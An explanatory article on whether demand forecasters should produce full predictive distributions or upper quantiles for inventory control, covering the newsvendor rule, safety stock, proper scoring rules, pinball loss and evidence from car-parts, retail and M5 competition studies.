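# Whole Demand Distributions or Upper Quantiles: What Forecasters Should Produce for Inventory Control

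## How a demand forecast becomes a stock level

Inventory control means deciding when to reorder an item and how much of it to keep. Demand is still unknown when the order is placed, so the decision depends on a forecast. A planner who wants to avoid shortages holds enough stock to cover nearly all the demand that might come, which means choosing one high point in the range of possible demands. Forecasters disagree about what they should supply for this decision. In Foresight (2006), a journal for forecasting practitioners, Tom Willemain argued that for items with irregular demand they should look at the entire distribution. John Boylan and Aris Syntetos held that scoring forecasts on the whole distribution can mislead and that its upper end matters more for stock. Stephan Kolassa replied in 2016 that a single point of the distribution may not be enough. Wang, Kang and Petropoulos (2023)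 present all three positions in *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand*.

A predictive distribution is a forecast that gives a probability to every possible level of demand. Adding up those probabilities from zero to x gives F(x), the probability that demand will be x or less. The 95% quantile is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least 0.95, so demand exceeds it at most 5% of the time. Upper quantiles are those high enough to serve as stock targets, typically the 90% quantile and above.

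### Irregular demand and the order-up-to level

The dispute developed around intermittent demand, which is zero in many periods and irregular in size when it occurs. Spare parts are the usual example. Boylan and Syntetos (2021) report in *Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, the standard book on the subject, that such parts can make up 60% or 70% of a company's inventory investment in some industries. They also run the greatest risk of becoming obsolete, but running out of one can ground an aircraft. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) studied 4,558 items from a live spare-parts contract and found no demand in 70% of the monthly records.

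Many firms control these items with an order-up-to policy. At each review the planner adds the stock on hand to the stock on order, subtracts any unfilled orders, and orders enough to raise the total to a fixed target, the order-up-to level. *Service Level Measures*, a chapter of Boylan and Syntetos's book, attributes the policy's popularity to its simplicity and robustness. The interval between reviews may be half a day in a grocery chain and much longer elsewhere.

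After ordering today, the planner cannot order again until the next review, R periods from now, and an order placed then will arrive after the supplier's lead time of L periods. Today's target must therefore cover all demand over the next L + R periods, which is called the protection period. In the simulations of Chin and colleagues, the protection period is seven months, with six for delivery and one for the review interval.

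The forecast must therefore cover total demand over the protection period, and adding up monthly quantiles does not generally give the quantile of that total. Take an item with a 4% chance of selling one unit in any month, independently of other months. Its 95% quantile is zero in every month, so a planner who summed the monthly quantiles over seven months would hold no stock. But the chance of at least one sale in those seven months is about 25%, and the 95% quantile of total demand is one unit.

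### The newsvendor rule

Which quantile should the target be? The classical answer comes from the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must buy papers in the morning before knowing the day's demand. Let cu be the cost of being one unit short and co the cost of having one unit left over. Suppose the stock is S and the seller considers one more unit. If demand turns out to be S or less, which happens with probability F(S), the extra unit is surplus and costs co. If demand is higher, the extra unit prevents a shortage and saves cu. Adding it changes the expected cost by

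co × F(S) − cu × (1 − F(S)) = (cu + co) × F(S) − cu.

This change is negative, and the extra unit worth buying, as long as F(S) is below the critical ratio, cu/(cu + co). Since F(S) never decreases as S grows, the expected cost falls up to a certain stock level and never falls again after it. The best stock is therefore the smallest S at which F(S) reaches the critical ratio, which is by definition the quantile of demand at that ratio. In *Optimal order sizing for the newsvendor model with discrete demand*, Reveliotis proves this rule for discrete demand and also shows that a stock between two possible demand levels never has a lower expected cost than both of them.

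MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching note *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* works through a small case. A gift shop buys silver ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and clears leftovers at $40. A missed sale costs $25 and a leftover $15, so the critical ratio is 25/40, or 0.625. Demand is at most six with probability 0.45 and at most seven with probability 0.75, so the shop should order seven. Ordering seven gives an expected profit of $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

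An ornament shop aims only a little above the middle of the distribution. Stock planners usually aim much higher because they can sell leftovers later. Khokhlov (2026), in *Multi-period Newsvendor Model*, worked with a clothing manufacturer whose item, after rescaling, sells for 100 and costs 60 to make. If unsold pieces were worthless, the critical ratio would be 40/100 and the right target the 40% quantile. But a leftover piece can be sold next period, and keeping it until then costs only 2.8. Khokhlov applies that holding cost to the average stock over the period and derives a ratio of (margin − half the holding cost) to (margin + half the holding cost), here 38.6/41.4, or 0.93. The margin is the same in both calculations, but the target rises from below the median to the 93% quantile because an unsold piece costs the manufacturer 2.8 instead of 60.

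### An example item

For example, demand for a spare part over one protection period might be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units with probability 0.70, 0.15, 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. Expected demand is 0.66 units. A shortage costs 19 per unit and a surplus costs 1, so the critical ratio is 19/20 and the target is the 95% quantile. The cumulative probability is 0.93 at three units and 0.96 at four, so the target is four units.

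The table follows a single protection period that begins with the full stock on the shelf.

| Stock | Expected surplus | Expected shortage | Expected cost | Cycle service level | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 12.54 | 70% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 7.54 | 85% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.21 | 5.54 | 90% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.11 | 4.54 | 93% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 3.38 | 0.04 | 4.14 | 96% | 93.9% |
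| 5 | 4.34 | 0.00 | 4.34 | 100% | 100% |

Stocking a fourth unit lowers the expected cost by 0.40, and stocking a fifth raises it by 0.20. A stock of four remains best for any critical ratio between 0.93 and 0.96, which corresponds to a shortage cost about 13 to 24 times the surplus cost. Because demand comes in a few whole units, the planner can misjudge the costs considerably and still hold the right stock.

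The last two columns measure service. The cycle service level is the probability that no shortage occurs in a protection period. *Inventory Optimization* (Vandeput, 2020) explains that with weekly orders, a level of 95% means enough stock in 19 weeks out of 20. The cycle service level equals F(S), so a manager who sets it has chosen a quantile without specifying costs. Many managers do this because the cost of a shortage is hard to estimate.

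The fill rate is the share of demanded units that comes from stock:

fill rate = 1 − expected shortage / expected demand.

At a stock of four, the fill rate is 1 − 0.04/0.66, or 93.9%. The fill rate and the cycle service level can differ widely for intermittent items. A planner who holds no stock has a fill rate of zero but a cycle service level of 70% here, because nobody asks for the part in 70% of periods. For that reason, Boylan and Syntetos's book also has a version of the cycle service level that counts only cycles with some demand. On that measure, a stock of four scores 86.7% instead of 96%.

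There is also some disagreement about the fill rate. Babiloni and Guijarro (2020), in *Fill Rate*, point out that a ratio of two expected values is not the same as the expected value of a ratio. They simulated 270 cases of a system in which the firm reorders a fixed quantity when stock falls to a trigger level and loses any sale it cannot fill. The usual formula underestimated the simulated fill rate in every case. In one example, it called for a trigger level of five units to reach a 75% target when four were enough. However, they measure the fill rate as the average of the shares filled in each cycle, which gives a cycle with one unit of demand as much weight as a cycle with ten. If the fill rate means the share of all demanded units that the firm supplies over many protection periods, the ratio of expected values is the right quantity for the example item.

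### The mean plus a safety factor

Few planners work from a table of probabilities. The textbook rule, which Bruzda (2016), in *Quantile Forecasting in Operational Planning and Inventory Management*, gives in its standard form, needs only a mean and a standard deviation:

S = μ × (L + R) + z × σ × √(L + R).

Here μ is mean demand per period, σ is its standard deviation, and z is the safety factor, which is read from the normal distribution and equals 1.645 for a 95% target. The part after the plus sign is the safety stock. If demand over the protection period is normally distributed, this rule is the same as the newsvendor rule, because every quantile of a normal distribution lies a fixed number of standard deviations from its mean. The rule is still in everyday use, and Chin and colleagues used it to set the stock for all 38 forecasting methods in their comparison.

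Using the square root also requires forecast errors in different weeks to be uncorrelated and equally variable, as *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) states. The errors must centre on zero too, or the standard deviation will mix a steady bias with random variation.

Even when all of that holds, the normal curve is the wrong shape for the example item. The standard deviation of its demand over the protection period is 1.29, so the rule gives 0.66 + 1.645 × 1.29 = 2.78, which a planner rounds up to three. The expected cost is then 4.54 instead of 4.14, about 10% more than necessary, and the fill rate drops from 93.9% to 83.3%. This happens because a normal curve with this mean and standard deviation puts about 30% of its probability on negative demand, which is impossible, and too little on demands of four and five.

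A larger safety factor does not fix this in general. For an 80% target, the rule gives 1.75, or two units after rounding, but the true 80% quantile is one. The rule overstocks the item at this target and understocks it at another because it assumes the wrong shape for the demand distribution.

A planner learns still less from the mean alone. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, compared two distributions for daily sales, both with a mean of 0.4 and a median of zero: a Poisson, the simplest model for counts, and a negative binomial, which allows more spread. Sales above three units are 34 times as likely under the negative binomial. Both distributions have a 95% quantile of two units, so the choice between them doesn't affect a stock level set there. At the 99% quantile, however, the stock level is two units under the Poisson and five under the negative binomial.

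The textbook rule still does tolerably well where demand is plentiful and roughly symmetric; its problems start with low, skewed counts. Bruzda tested 26 procedures on 30 series such as gas supply, water demand and supermarket cheese sales, most of them much smoother than spare-parts demand. At the 95% quantile, the textbook rule had the lowest average loss once the most extreme series were left out, although it was seldom the best for any one series. Bruzda calls it a "safe choice". The evidence is thin, with only four forecasts per series, but it fits the arithmetic.

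### What to estimate, what to deliver, what to score

The newsvendor rule produces a single number, but whether a forecaster needs to care about anything else involves three separate questions.

A forecaster can estimate a mean and a standard deviation and assume a shape for the distribution, model the whole distribution of demand over the protection period, or estimate the 95% quantile directly from the data. Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues (2022), in *Inventory – forecasting: Mind the gap*, observe that most forecasts in this field are still of the mean, though stock control may require the variance, other quantiles or the entire distribution.

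The forecast a planner needs depends on the decision being made. For the example item, whose costs are settled, "four units" is enough to set the stock level, but a planner who must also report the expected fill rate needs more information.

A firm choosing between forecasting methods has to decide what to score. *Accuracy and Its Implications*, another chapter of Boylan and Syntetos's book, separates measures of accuracy, which may concern the mean or the whole distribution, from accuracy-implication metrics, which measure the stock and service that result from a forecast. The two can give different results. Suppose a rival forecast for the example item gave zero demand a probability of 0.40 and one unit 0.45, and was correct from two units upwards. Its 95% quantile would still be four, so the firm's stock, cost and service would not change, but the forecast would score much worse on a measure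 of the whole distribution.

Writers on this subject often move between what to estimate, what to deliver and how to score it without saying so. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, argue for forecasting full distributions because specific quantiles determine order-up-to levels. That may well be sound advice about estimation, but the premise alone supports only delivering a quantile. The 2006 articles dealt with accuracy metrics, and so with scoring. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, claims that inventory control needs forecasts of entire discrete distributions, which is also a claim about estimation. One could accept it and still agree with Boylan and Syntetos on how to score the resulting forecasts.

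## Ways to score a whole predicted distribution

The most common accuracy measures compare a single predicted number with the demand that followed. The mean absolute error, for example, is the average gap between the two. For items that rarely sell, a forecast of zero often has the smallest mean absolute error.

This happens because the median of a distribution is the number with the smallest expected absolute error. The example part from the previous section has no demand in 70% of protection periods, so its median is zero. A forecast of zero is off by 0.66 units on average, while a forecast of the true mean is off by 0.92. A forecaster judged on absolute error therefore does best by predicting zero, and a planner who acted on that forecast would never stock the part. With Poisson demand, the median is zero whenever the mean is below 0.69, so zero has the smallest expected absolute error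 even for an item that sells an average of two units every three periods.

Percentage errors divide by actual demand, so they are undefined when demand is zero, as it often is. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides an item's absolute error by the average absolute error of a simple rule that predicts each period's demand to equal the last period's. MASE is nearly always defined and can be compared across items. But as Kolassa points out, dividing every forecast's error by the same number does not change which forecast has the smallest error, so a forecast of zero can still have the lowest score.

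Squared error avoids this trap because the mean minimises it. But it cannot distinguish two forecasts with the same mean, such as Kolassa's Poisson and negative binomial distributions from the previous section. Their medians are also equal, so they give the same point forecast under either measure. Yet sales exceed three units on about one day in 1,300 under the Poisson and one day in 38 under the negative binomial. Distinguishing the two requires a measure calculated from the predicted probabilities.

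### Willemain's chi-square comparison

Willemain (2006), in *Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demands*, proposed checking the forecast at each distinct level of demand and using the chi-square statistic as an overall verdict. The inputs are one predicted distribution and a record of past periods. Multiplying each predicted probability by the number of periods gives an expected count E for that demand level, which the forecaster compares with the observed count O:

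χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

The statistic is zero when the counts agree exactly and grows as they diverge.

Suppose that over 100 protection periods, demands of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units for the example part occurred 70, 15, 5, 3, 3 and 4 times, exactly matching its true probabilities. A forecaster who assumed a Poisson distribution with the correct mean of 0.66 would expect about 52 periods with no demand, 34 with one unit, 11 with two and three with more than two. The chi-square statistic is 37.6, far above the 7.8 that a correct forecast would exceed only 5% of the time. The largest contribution, 16.9, comes from demands of three or more, which occurred ten times rather than the expected three.

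However, the 7.8 threshold is approximate, and textbooks commonly advise merging categories until each has an expected count of at least five. Here that means merging all demands of two or more. The Poisson forecast predicts 14.2 such periods and the record has 15, so the test no longer detects the error in the upper tail. It still rejects the Poisson forecast, with a statistic of 17.2, but almost entirely because of the errors at zero and one. With short records, the test is weakest at the demand levels that determine the stock.

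Wang and colleagues note that the method also assumes demand is independent from period to period and always has the same distribution. If a part sold every month in winter and never in summer, a forecast that gave every month a 50% chance of a sale would match the yearly frequencies but be wrong in all twelve months.

*Sales Forecasts* (Baudin, 2021) describes a variant, based on an idea of the forecasting specialist Stefan de Kok, that allows each period to have its own distribution. The forecaster divides every predicted distribution into, say, ten bins of equal probability and notes which bin the outcome falls into. If the forecasts are right, each bin collects about a tenth of the outcomes, whatever the shapes of the distributions, and a chi-square test can check this. The bins are a problem for intermittent demand. For the example part, zero demand alone has a probability of 0.70, so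 it would have to fill seven of the ten bins.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) works without bins. It converts the demand y that occurred into u = F(y), the probability that the predicted distribution F gave to demand of y or less. If demand is continuous and the forecasts are correct, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counts cannot produce an even spread, because many periods can share the same value of u. For the example part, every period without demand gives u = 0.70.

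Kolassa therefore used a randomised version, which draws u at random between F(y − 1) and F(y), counting F(−1) as zero. A period with no demand gives a u between 0 and 0.70, and a demand of four gives a u between 0.93 and 0.96. Each interval is as wide as the forecast probability of that demand, which is 0.03 for a demand of four, so correct forecasts again produce an even spread.

Forecasters usually plot these values as a histogram. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains that a U shape often means the predicted distributions are too narrow, and that a hump may mean they are too wide. The Poisson forecast for the example part would produce a U. In a ten-bar histogram scaled so that a correct forecast gives every bar a height of 1, its first five bars would each have a height of 1.35, the seventh to ninth 0.44, and the last 1.31.

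Two analysts with the same data can get slightly different histograms because the draws are random. In *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) proposed a version without randomness that spreads each outcome's weight evenly across its interval.

Neither version measures how informative a forecast is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted distribution is. They give the example of a forecast of Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July taken from past years' records, which is calibrated by construction but often not sharp. Similarly, the year-round forecast for the winter part would produce a flat PIT histogram over a full year.

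### Proper scores

A firm that wants to rank forecasting methods needs a score that reflects both calibration and sharpness. One intuitive score, the probability that the forecast gave to the demand that occurred, can reward a false forecast. Higher values are better, and for the example part, a forecaster who reported the true probabilities would average 0.52, while one who declared zero demand certain would average 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery show the same problem with a continuous version of this score.

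A score is proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats them as penalties, so lower is better. The formulas below follow that convention.

The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the predicted probability of the demand that occurred. It is strictly proper, but it depends only on that probability, so placing probability on nearby values does not improve the score. It is also sensitive to outcomes that the forecast gave a very low probability, and it is infinite if that probability was zero. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) warns that this happens when a forecaster builds the distribution from simulated samples and none contains the value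 that occurs. A histogram of past demand has the same problem whenever demand for an item exceeds its previous maximum.

The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities with the outcome at every demand level:

RPS = Σ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])², summed over x = 0, 1, 2, …

The term 1[y ≤ x] equals one if demand was x or less and zero otherwise. To see why the score is proper, let F be the true distribution and G the forecast. At each level x, the expected value of the squared gap is

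F(x) × (1 − F(x)) + (G(x) − F(x))².

The forecaster cannot affect the first part, and the second is smallest when G(x) equals F(x). Wang and colleagues call the version for counts the distributional ranked probability score, while other writers call it the discrete ranked probability score. Both names are abbreviated DRPS. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum and gives the CRPS, which is also an average of the pinball loss over all quantile levels.

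Unlike the logarithmic score, the ranked probability score accounts for how far the forecast is from actual demand. If demand is five, a forecast concentrated on four scores better than one concentrated on zero. This suits inventory control because being one unit short costs less than being five short. The score is measured in units of demand, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number. The forecast of certain zero demand therefore averages 0.66 on the example part, but the true distribution averages 0.53, so the zero forecast no longer has the best score.

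The next table applies both scores to the example part, for the true distribution and for the Poisson forecast with the same mean.

| Demand | True probability | Poisson probability | Log score, true | Log score, Poisson | RPS, true | RPS, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.341 | 1.90 | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.113 | 3.00 | 2.18 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
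| 3 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 3.51 | 5.50 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 3.22 | 7.53 | 3.81 | 3.93 |
| Average | | | 1.02 | 1.31 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

On average, the Poisson scores worse than the true distribution on both measures, by 28% on the logarithmic score but only 8% on the ranked probability score. The Poisson understates the probability of a demand of five by a factor of about 75. When demand is five, its logarithmic score is more than twice that of the true distribution, but its ranked probability score is only 3% higher. About three quarters of the gap in average ranked probability scores comes from the Poisson's error in the probability of zero demand.

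A simulation in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for a continuous quantity. It drew outcomes from a normal distribution and scored a forecast whose standard deviation was 15% too small. The average CRPS rose by only 0.6% (from 0.56 to 0.57 after rounding), yet outcomes would exceed that forecast's 95% quantile about 8% of the time instead of 5%. A small difference in CRPS can therefore matter a good deal to a planner.

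### A test on 1,046 car parts

Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, used both scores to compare forecasting models on monthly demand for parts from a US car manufacturer. Of the 2,509 parts with complete 51-month records, they kept the 1,046 that had sold in at least ten months, including at least one of the first 15 months and one of the last 15. These parts sold about once every 2.5 months. The variance of their demand averaged 1.9 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion.

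The study combined three distributions with three assumptions about the mean. The distributions were the Poisson, the negative binomial and the "hurdle shifted Poisson", which gives a probability that anything sells and, if so, models the quantity sold as one plus a Poisson number. The mean could be fixed, follow exponential smoothing, or follow a damped version of it. Exponential smoothing makes each month's mean a weighted average of the previous month's mean and demand, and the damped version also pulls the mean back towards a long-run level.

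Snyder and colleagues fitted each model to the first 45 months and tested it on the last six. They scored forecasts of demand one month ahead and of total demand over all six months. They used the ranked probability score and the logarithmic score, which they call the prediction likelihood score. The table gives each model's improvement over the fixed-mean Poisson as 100 times a difference in logarithms. Small values are close to percentages, and higher values are better.

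| Model | Log score, one month | RPS, one month | MASE, one month | RPS, six-month total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean, Poisson | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed mean, hurdle | 12.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed mean, negative binomial | 14.5 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Damped mean, Poisson | 10.9 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 33.0 |
| Damped mean, hurdle | 16.9 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 34.1 |
| Damped mean, negative binomial | 20.5 | 25.7 | 15.9 | 41.6 |
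| Moving mean, Poisson | 10.2 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 38.2 |
| Moving mean, hurdle | 17.2 | 22.7 | 15.8 | 37.1 |
| Moving mean, negative binomial | 20.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 | 44.2 |
| Croston's method, adapted | 15.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 | 28.2 |
| Zero every month | −∞ | 10.0 | 68.4 | −2.8 |

Croston's method, the classic technique for intermittent demand, separately smooths the size of orders and the time between them. Snyder and colleagues adapted it to produce a full distribution.

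MASE gives the three fixed-mean models identical results because they all predict the same mean. It also ranks forecasting zero every month far ahead of everything else, with about half the error of the fixed-mean Poisson. Snyder and colleagues remark that a firm that chose its method on this measure would hold no safety stock for any item.

The negative binomial with a changing mean does best on both distribution scores, but the main reason depends on the score. On the logarithmic score, replacing the Poisson with the negative binomial gains more (14.5) than letting the Poisson's mean change (10.2). On the ranked probability score, letting the mean change gains more (18.4 against 13.7), and for six-month totals it gains more than three times as much as switching to the negative binomial. This fits the example above, where a tail that was too thin affected the logarithmic score much more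 than the ranked probability score.

The bottom row also gives reason for caution about the ranked probability score, because the zero forecast beat the fixed-mean Poisson by 10 points one month ahead. Demand for many of these parts had probably fallen by the test months, making a mean based on the previous 45 months too high. The zero forecast also had a smaller absolute error for six-month totals, which would be surprising for parts that sell every 2.5 months if their demand had held steady. The logarithmic score rules out the zero forecast altogether, but it is so sensitive that, for six-month totals, Snyder and colleagues had to trim the most extreme 2% of scores before averaging.

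Their test covers only six months and excluded the slowest-moving parts. They also averaged the ranked probability scores across parts without adjusting for sales volume, so errors on faster sellers weighed more. Corani and colleagues recommend dividing each item's score by a measure of its scale before averaging. They compared the Poisson with the negative binomial on 30,490 daily series of Walmart sales, using three scales and test periods of one to 28 days. The negative binomial had the better average CRPS every time.

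A newer comparison supports the negative binomial more than the hurdle model. In *fable.intermittent*, Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) ran exponential-smoothing versions of both, along with nine other methods, on car parts, aircraft parts, pasta sales and Walmart sales. The negative binomial almost always ranked in the top five, whichever measure was used. The hurdle model predicted the middle of the distribution well, but its error score for the 99.5% quantile was nearly double the negative binomial's on car parts and pasta. Damato and colleagues attribute this to the thin tail of the Poisson distribution that the hurdle model uses for quantities sold. On the aircraft parts, however, where 90% of months had no demand, the hurdle model scored best of all eleven methods at the 97.5% quantile.

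### A test on two retailers

Retail sales vary with price changes, weekdays and holidays, which a model based only on past demand cannot anticipate. In a 2016 study, Kolassa forecast daily sales up to 100 days ahead for 1,000 series from each of two European retailers. He showed results for three methods in a talk on the study that year. One was a histogram for each weekday, so the forecast for next Friday was the distribution of sales on past Fridays. The other two were Poisson and negative binomial regressions on day of the week, price, trend and Christmas.

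Kolassa tested whether the randomised PIT values of these forecasts were spread evenly. He pooled the values from all of a retailer's series into one test, and also tested each series separately and compared the results across methods. Poisson regression did clearly worst because it could not represent the overdispersion in sales. The weekday histograms did about as well as negative binomial regression, even though they used no information about price, trend or Christmas.

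That doesn't make the two equally useful, because the PIT measures only calibration. A histogram can be well calibrated over many Fridays and still miss the effect of a price cut on one of them. A proper score would penalize that miss, and Kolassa compares forecasting models on both proper scores and the PIT. Still, simple histograms are serious competitors. Damato and colleagues found that distributions fitted to past demand without any time pattern were hard to beat in the middle of the distribution, especially where records were short or sales very sparse.

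All three of Kolassa's methods gave too little probability to high sales at both retailers. For the histograms, this may be partly because they cannot predict sales above the highest in their record. But negative binomial regression also underestimated the probability of high sales, even though it has no such limit. A planner who set stock at a high quantile of any of these forecasts would probably have run out more often than intended.

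## Ways to score the upper quantiles

A planner who stocks to the 95% quantile needs a way to judge that one number. Its distance from actual demand is a poor guide, because a correct 95% quantile is at or above demand at least 19 times out of 20. The usual measure is the pinball loss, which charges more for errors in one direction than in the other. If q is the forecast for level τ and demand turns out to be y, the loss is

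τ × (y − q) when demand is above the forecast, and

(1 − τ) × (q − y) when demand is below it.

At the 95% level, each unit by which demand exceeds the forecast adds 0.95 to the total loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.05. With a forecast of four units for the example part, a period without demand adds 0.20 and a period with a demand of five adds 0.95.

The two rates work like the shortage and surplus costs in the newsvendor problem, with τ as the critical ratio. The true quantile therefore minimizes the expected loss, so the pinball loss is a proper score for a single quantile.

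Readers who look up the formula may find the weights reversed. Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper on combining forecasts puts τ on forecasts that are too high and 1 − τ on those that are too low, which is probably a misprint. A model trained with that formula to forecast the 95% quantile would return the 5% quantile instead, which would mean holding no stock of the example part.

### Pinball loss as stock cost

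A planner with stock S pays cu for each unit short and co for each unit left over. Dividing both by cu + co gives the critical ratio and one minus the critical ratio, which are the two rates in the pinball loss. So in every period

cost = (cu + co) × pinball loss at the critical ratio.

The example part has unit costs of 19 and 1, so its expected costs are 20 times its expected pinball losses at the 95% level. A stock of four units has an expected cost of 4.14 and an expected loss of 0.207. The Poisson forecast from the previous section has a 95% quantile of two units. Stocking two units raises the expected cost to 5.54 and the expected loss to 0.277, both about a third higher.

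Bruzda treats pinball loss as the most important accuracy measure for quantile forecasts in operations, since it is often proportional to the real logistic cost. The loss is exactly proportional to cost only if cost rises linearly with each unit short or left over. The ratio of cost to loss also differs between items. A part with unit shortage and surplus costs of 19 and 1 has the same critical ratio as a part with costs of 1,900 and 100. Forecasts for the two could have the same pinball loss, but errors on the second would cost 100 times as much. For its total score to track its total cost, a firm has to multiply each item's loss by that item's cu + co before adding up.

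### The CRPS as an average over all cost ratios

The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, as *CRPS Learning* (2021) sets out. At any demand x above the actual demand y, the CRPS integrand is (1 − F(x))², which is twice the integral of 1 − τ over the levels τ from F(x) to 1. Those are the levels whose forecast quantile Q(τ) lies above x. Integrating over every x above y therefore counts each level once for every unit between y and its quantile. The total for that level is 2 × (1 − τ) × (Q(τ) − y), which is twice the pinball loss of a quantile that was too high. Below y, the integrand is F(x)², and the same steps give twice the loss of the quantiles that were too low. For counts, F is flat between whole numbers, so the ranked probability score is also twice the integral of the pinball loss.

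Combined with the cost formula, this makes the CRPS the average cost over planners whose critical ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and whose unit costs for surplus and missing stock add up to 2. Half of these planners lose more on a surplus unit than on a missing one, so they stock below the median, which few real planners do. Only a tenth stock at the 90% quantile or higher.

For the example part, quantile levels below the median contribute 31% of the true distribution's average score, and levels of 90% and above contribute 7%. Because the high levels contribute so little, the Poisson forecast's ranked probability score was only 8% worse than the true distribution's, even though using that forecast would raise the planner's cost by a third. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes that Gneiting and Ranjan used the integral to build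 versions of the score that put more weight on chosen levels.

### Nine levels in the M5 competition

The best-known use of pinball loss in demand forecasting is the M5 Uncertainty competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast Walmart's sales for the next 28 days. It had 42,840 series, ranging from single products in single stores to the company's total sales, and entrants supplied nine quantiles for each. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes these quantiles as the median and the ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals, so the levels were 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5%.

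The organisers averaged the pinball loss over the 28 days for each series and level. They then divided it by the series' average day-to-day change in past sales, so that fast sellers would not dominate the score. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) describes the remaining steps, a plain average over the levels and then a weighted average over the series. In the competition, series with higher revenue had more weight.

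Four of the competition's nine quantile levels are below the median, where the right forecast for a slow seller is usually zero. None lies between 83.5% and 97.5%, so the competition never scored the 90% or 95% quantile. The two highest levels are 22% of the list but contribute much less to the score, because losses shrink towards the ends of the distribution. If forecasts for the example part were correct at all nine levels, the top two would account for 8% of the total loss, and the 50%, 75% and 83.5% levels would account for 74%.

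The entries show the same pattern. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, fitted several count distributions to the product-store series. The negative binomial's average loss was about 8% lower than that of ARIMA, a standard time-series model and the best of the organisers' benchmarks. Most of the gain came at the 50% and 75% levels, so it is weak evidence of better forecasts for a stock target of 95% or more.

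The overall ranking also combined very different planning problems. De Rezende's team came sixth out of 909 overall but first on single products in single stores, the level it considered most relevant to supply-chain decisions. Kolassa (2021) found in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that, at that level, quantiles read directly from each product's past sales on the same weekday were competitive with the top 50 entries. They scored 0.310, compared with 0.360 for a Poisson distribution (lower is better). For Walmart's total sales, the same method did far worse than the winners.

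*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the published forecasts of the 50 best teams into full distributions and rescored them. Teams with narrower distributions ranked higher on the CRPS, and teams with wider ones ranked higher on the logarithmic score. A distribution that is too narrow usually puts the upper quantiles too low, so a stock planner has reason to check whether the narrow forecasts understated high demand. The rankings alone don't prove that they did.

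*Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) still uses the unweighted average, following the M5, and gives every level equal weight to represent uncertainty fairly across the distribution. That is reasonable for someone who needs the whole distribution, but a planner with one service target has a different aim.

### Coverage

Coverage is a simpler check that managers often find easier to understand. It is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile, so a 95% quantile should have coverage of about 95%. If every protection period began with stock at the forecast level, coverage would equal the cycle service level the firm achieved.

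Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, calculate coverage at 100 evenly spaced levels and average the gaps between stated and observed shares. Bruzda, who calls coverage the hit ratio, uses it to check whether a forecast qualifies as a quantile forecast, then compares methods by pinball loss.

Coverage can't replace the pinball loss because it ignores the size of errors and the timing of demand. If a manager asks only for coverage of at least 95%, a constant forecast of 50 units for the example part passes with 100%. A poor forecast can also meet a target of exactly 95%. Suppose a part sells only in the six winter months, and demand in those months exceeds nine units 10% of the time. A constant forecast of nine has exactly 95% coverage over the year, yet the firm runs short in one winter month out of ten and holds nine unneeded units all summer. The pinball loss penalizes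 the summer forecasts, since each summer month adds 0.45 for a forecast of nine and nothing for a forecast of zero.

A forecaster could even reach 95% without looking at the data, by forecasting a million units in 19 periods out of 20 and a number below zero in the other. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) discusses stricter checks that compare forecasts with the outcomes that followed forecasts of similar size. These checks would detect the million-unit trick but not the constant forecast for the winter part, because that forecast never changes and 95% of the outcomes are at or below it.

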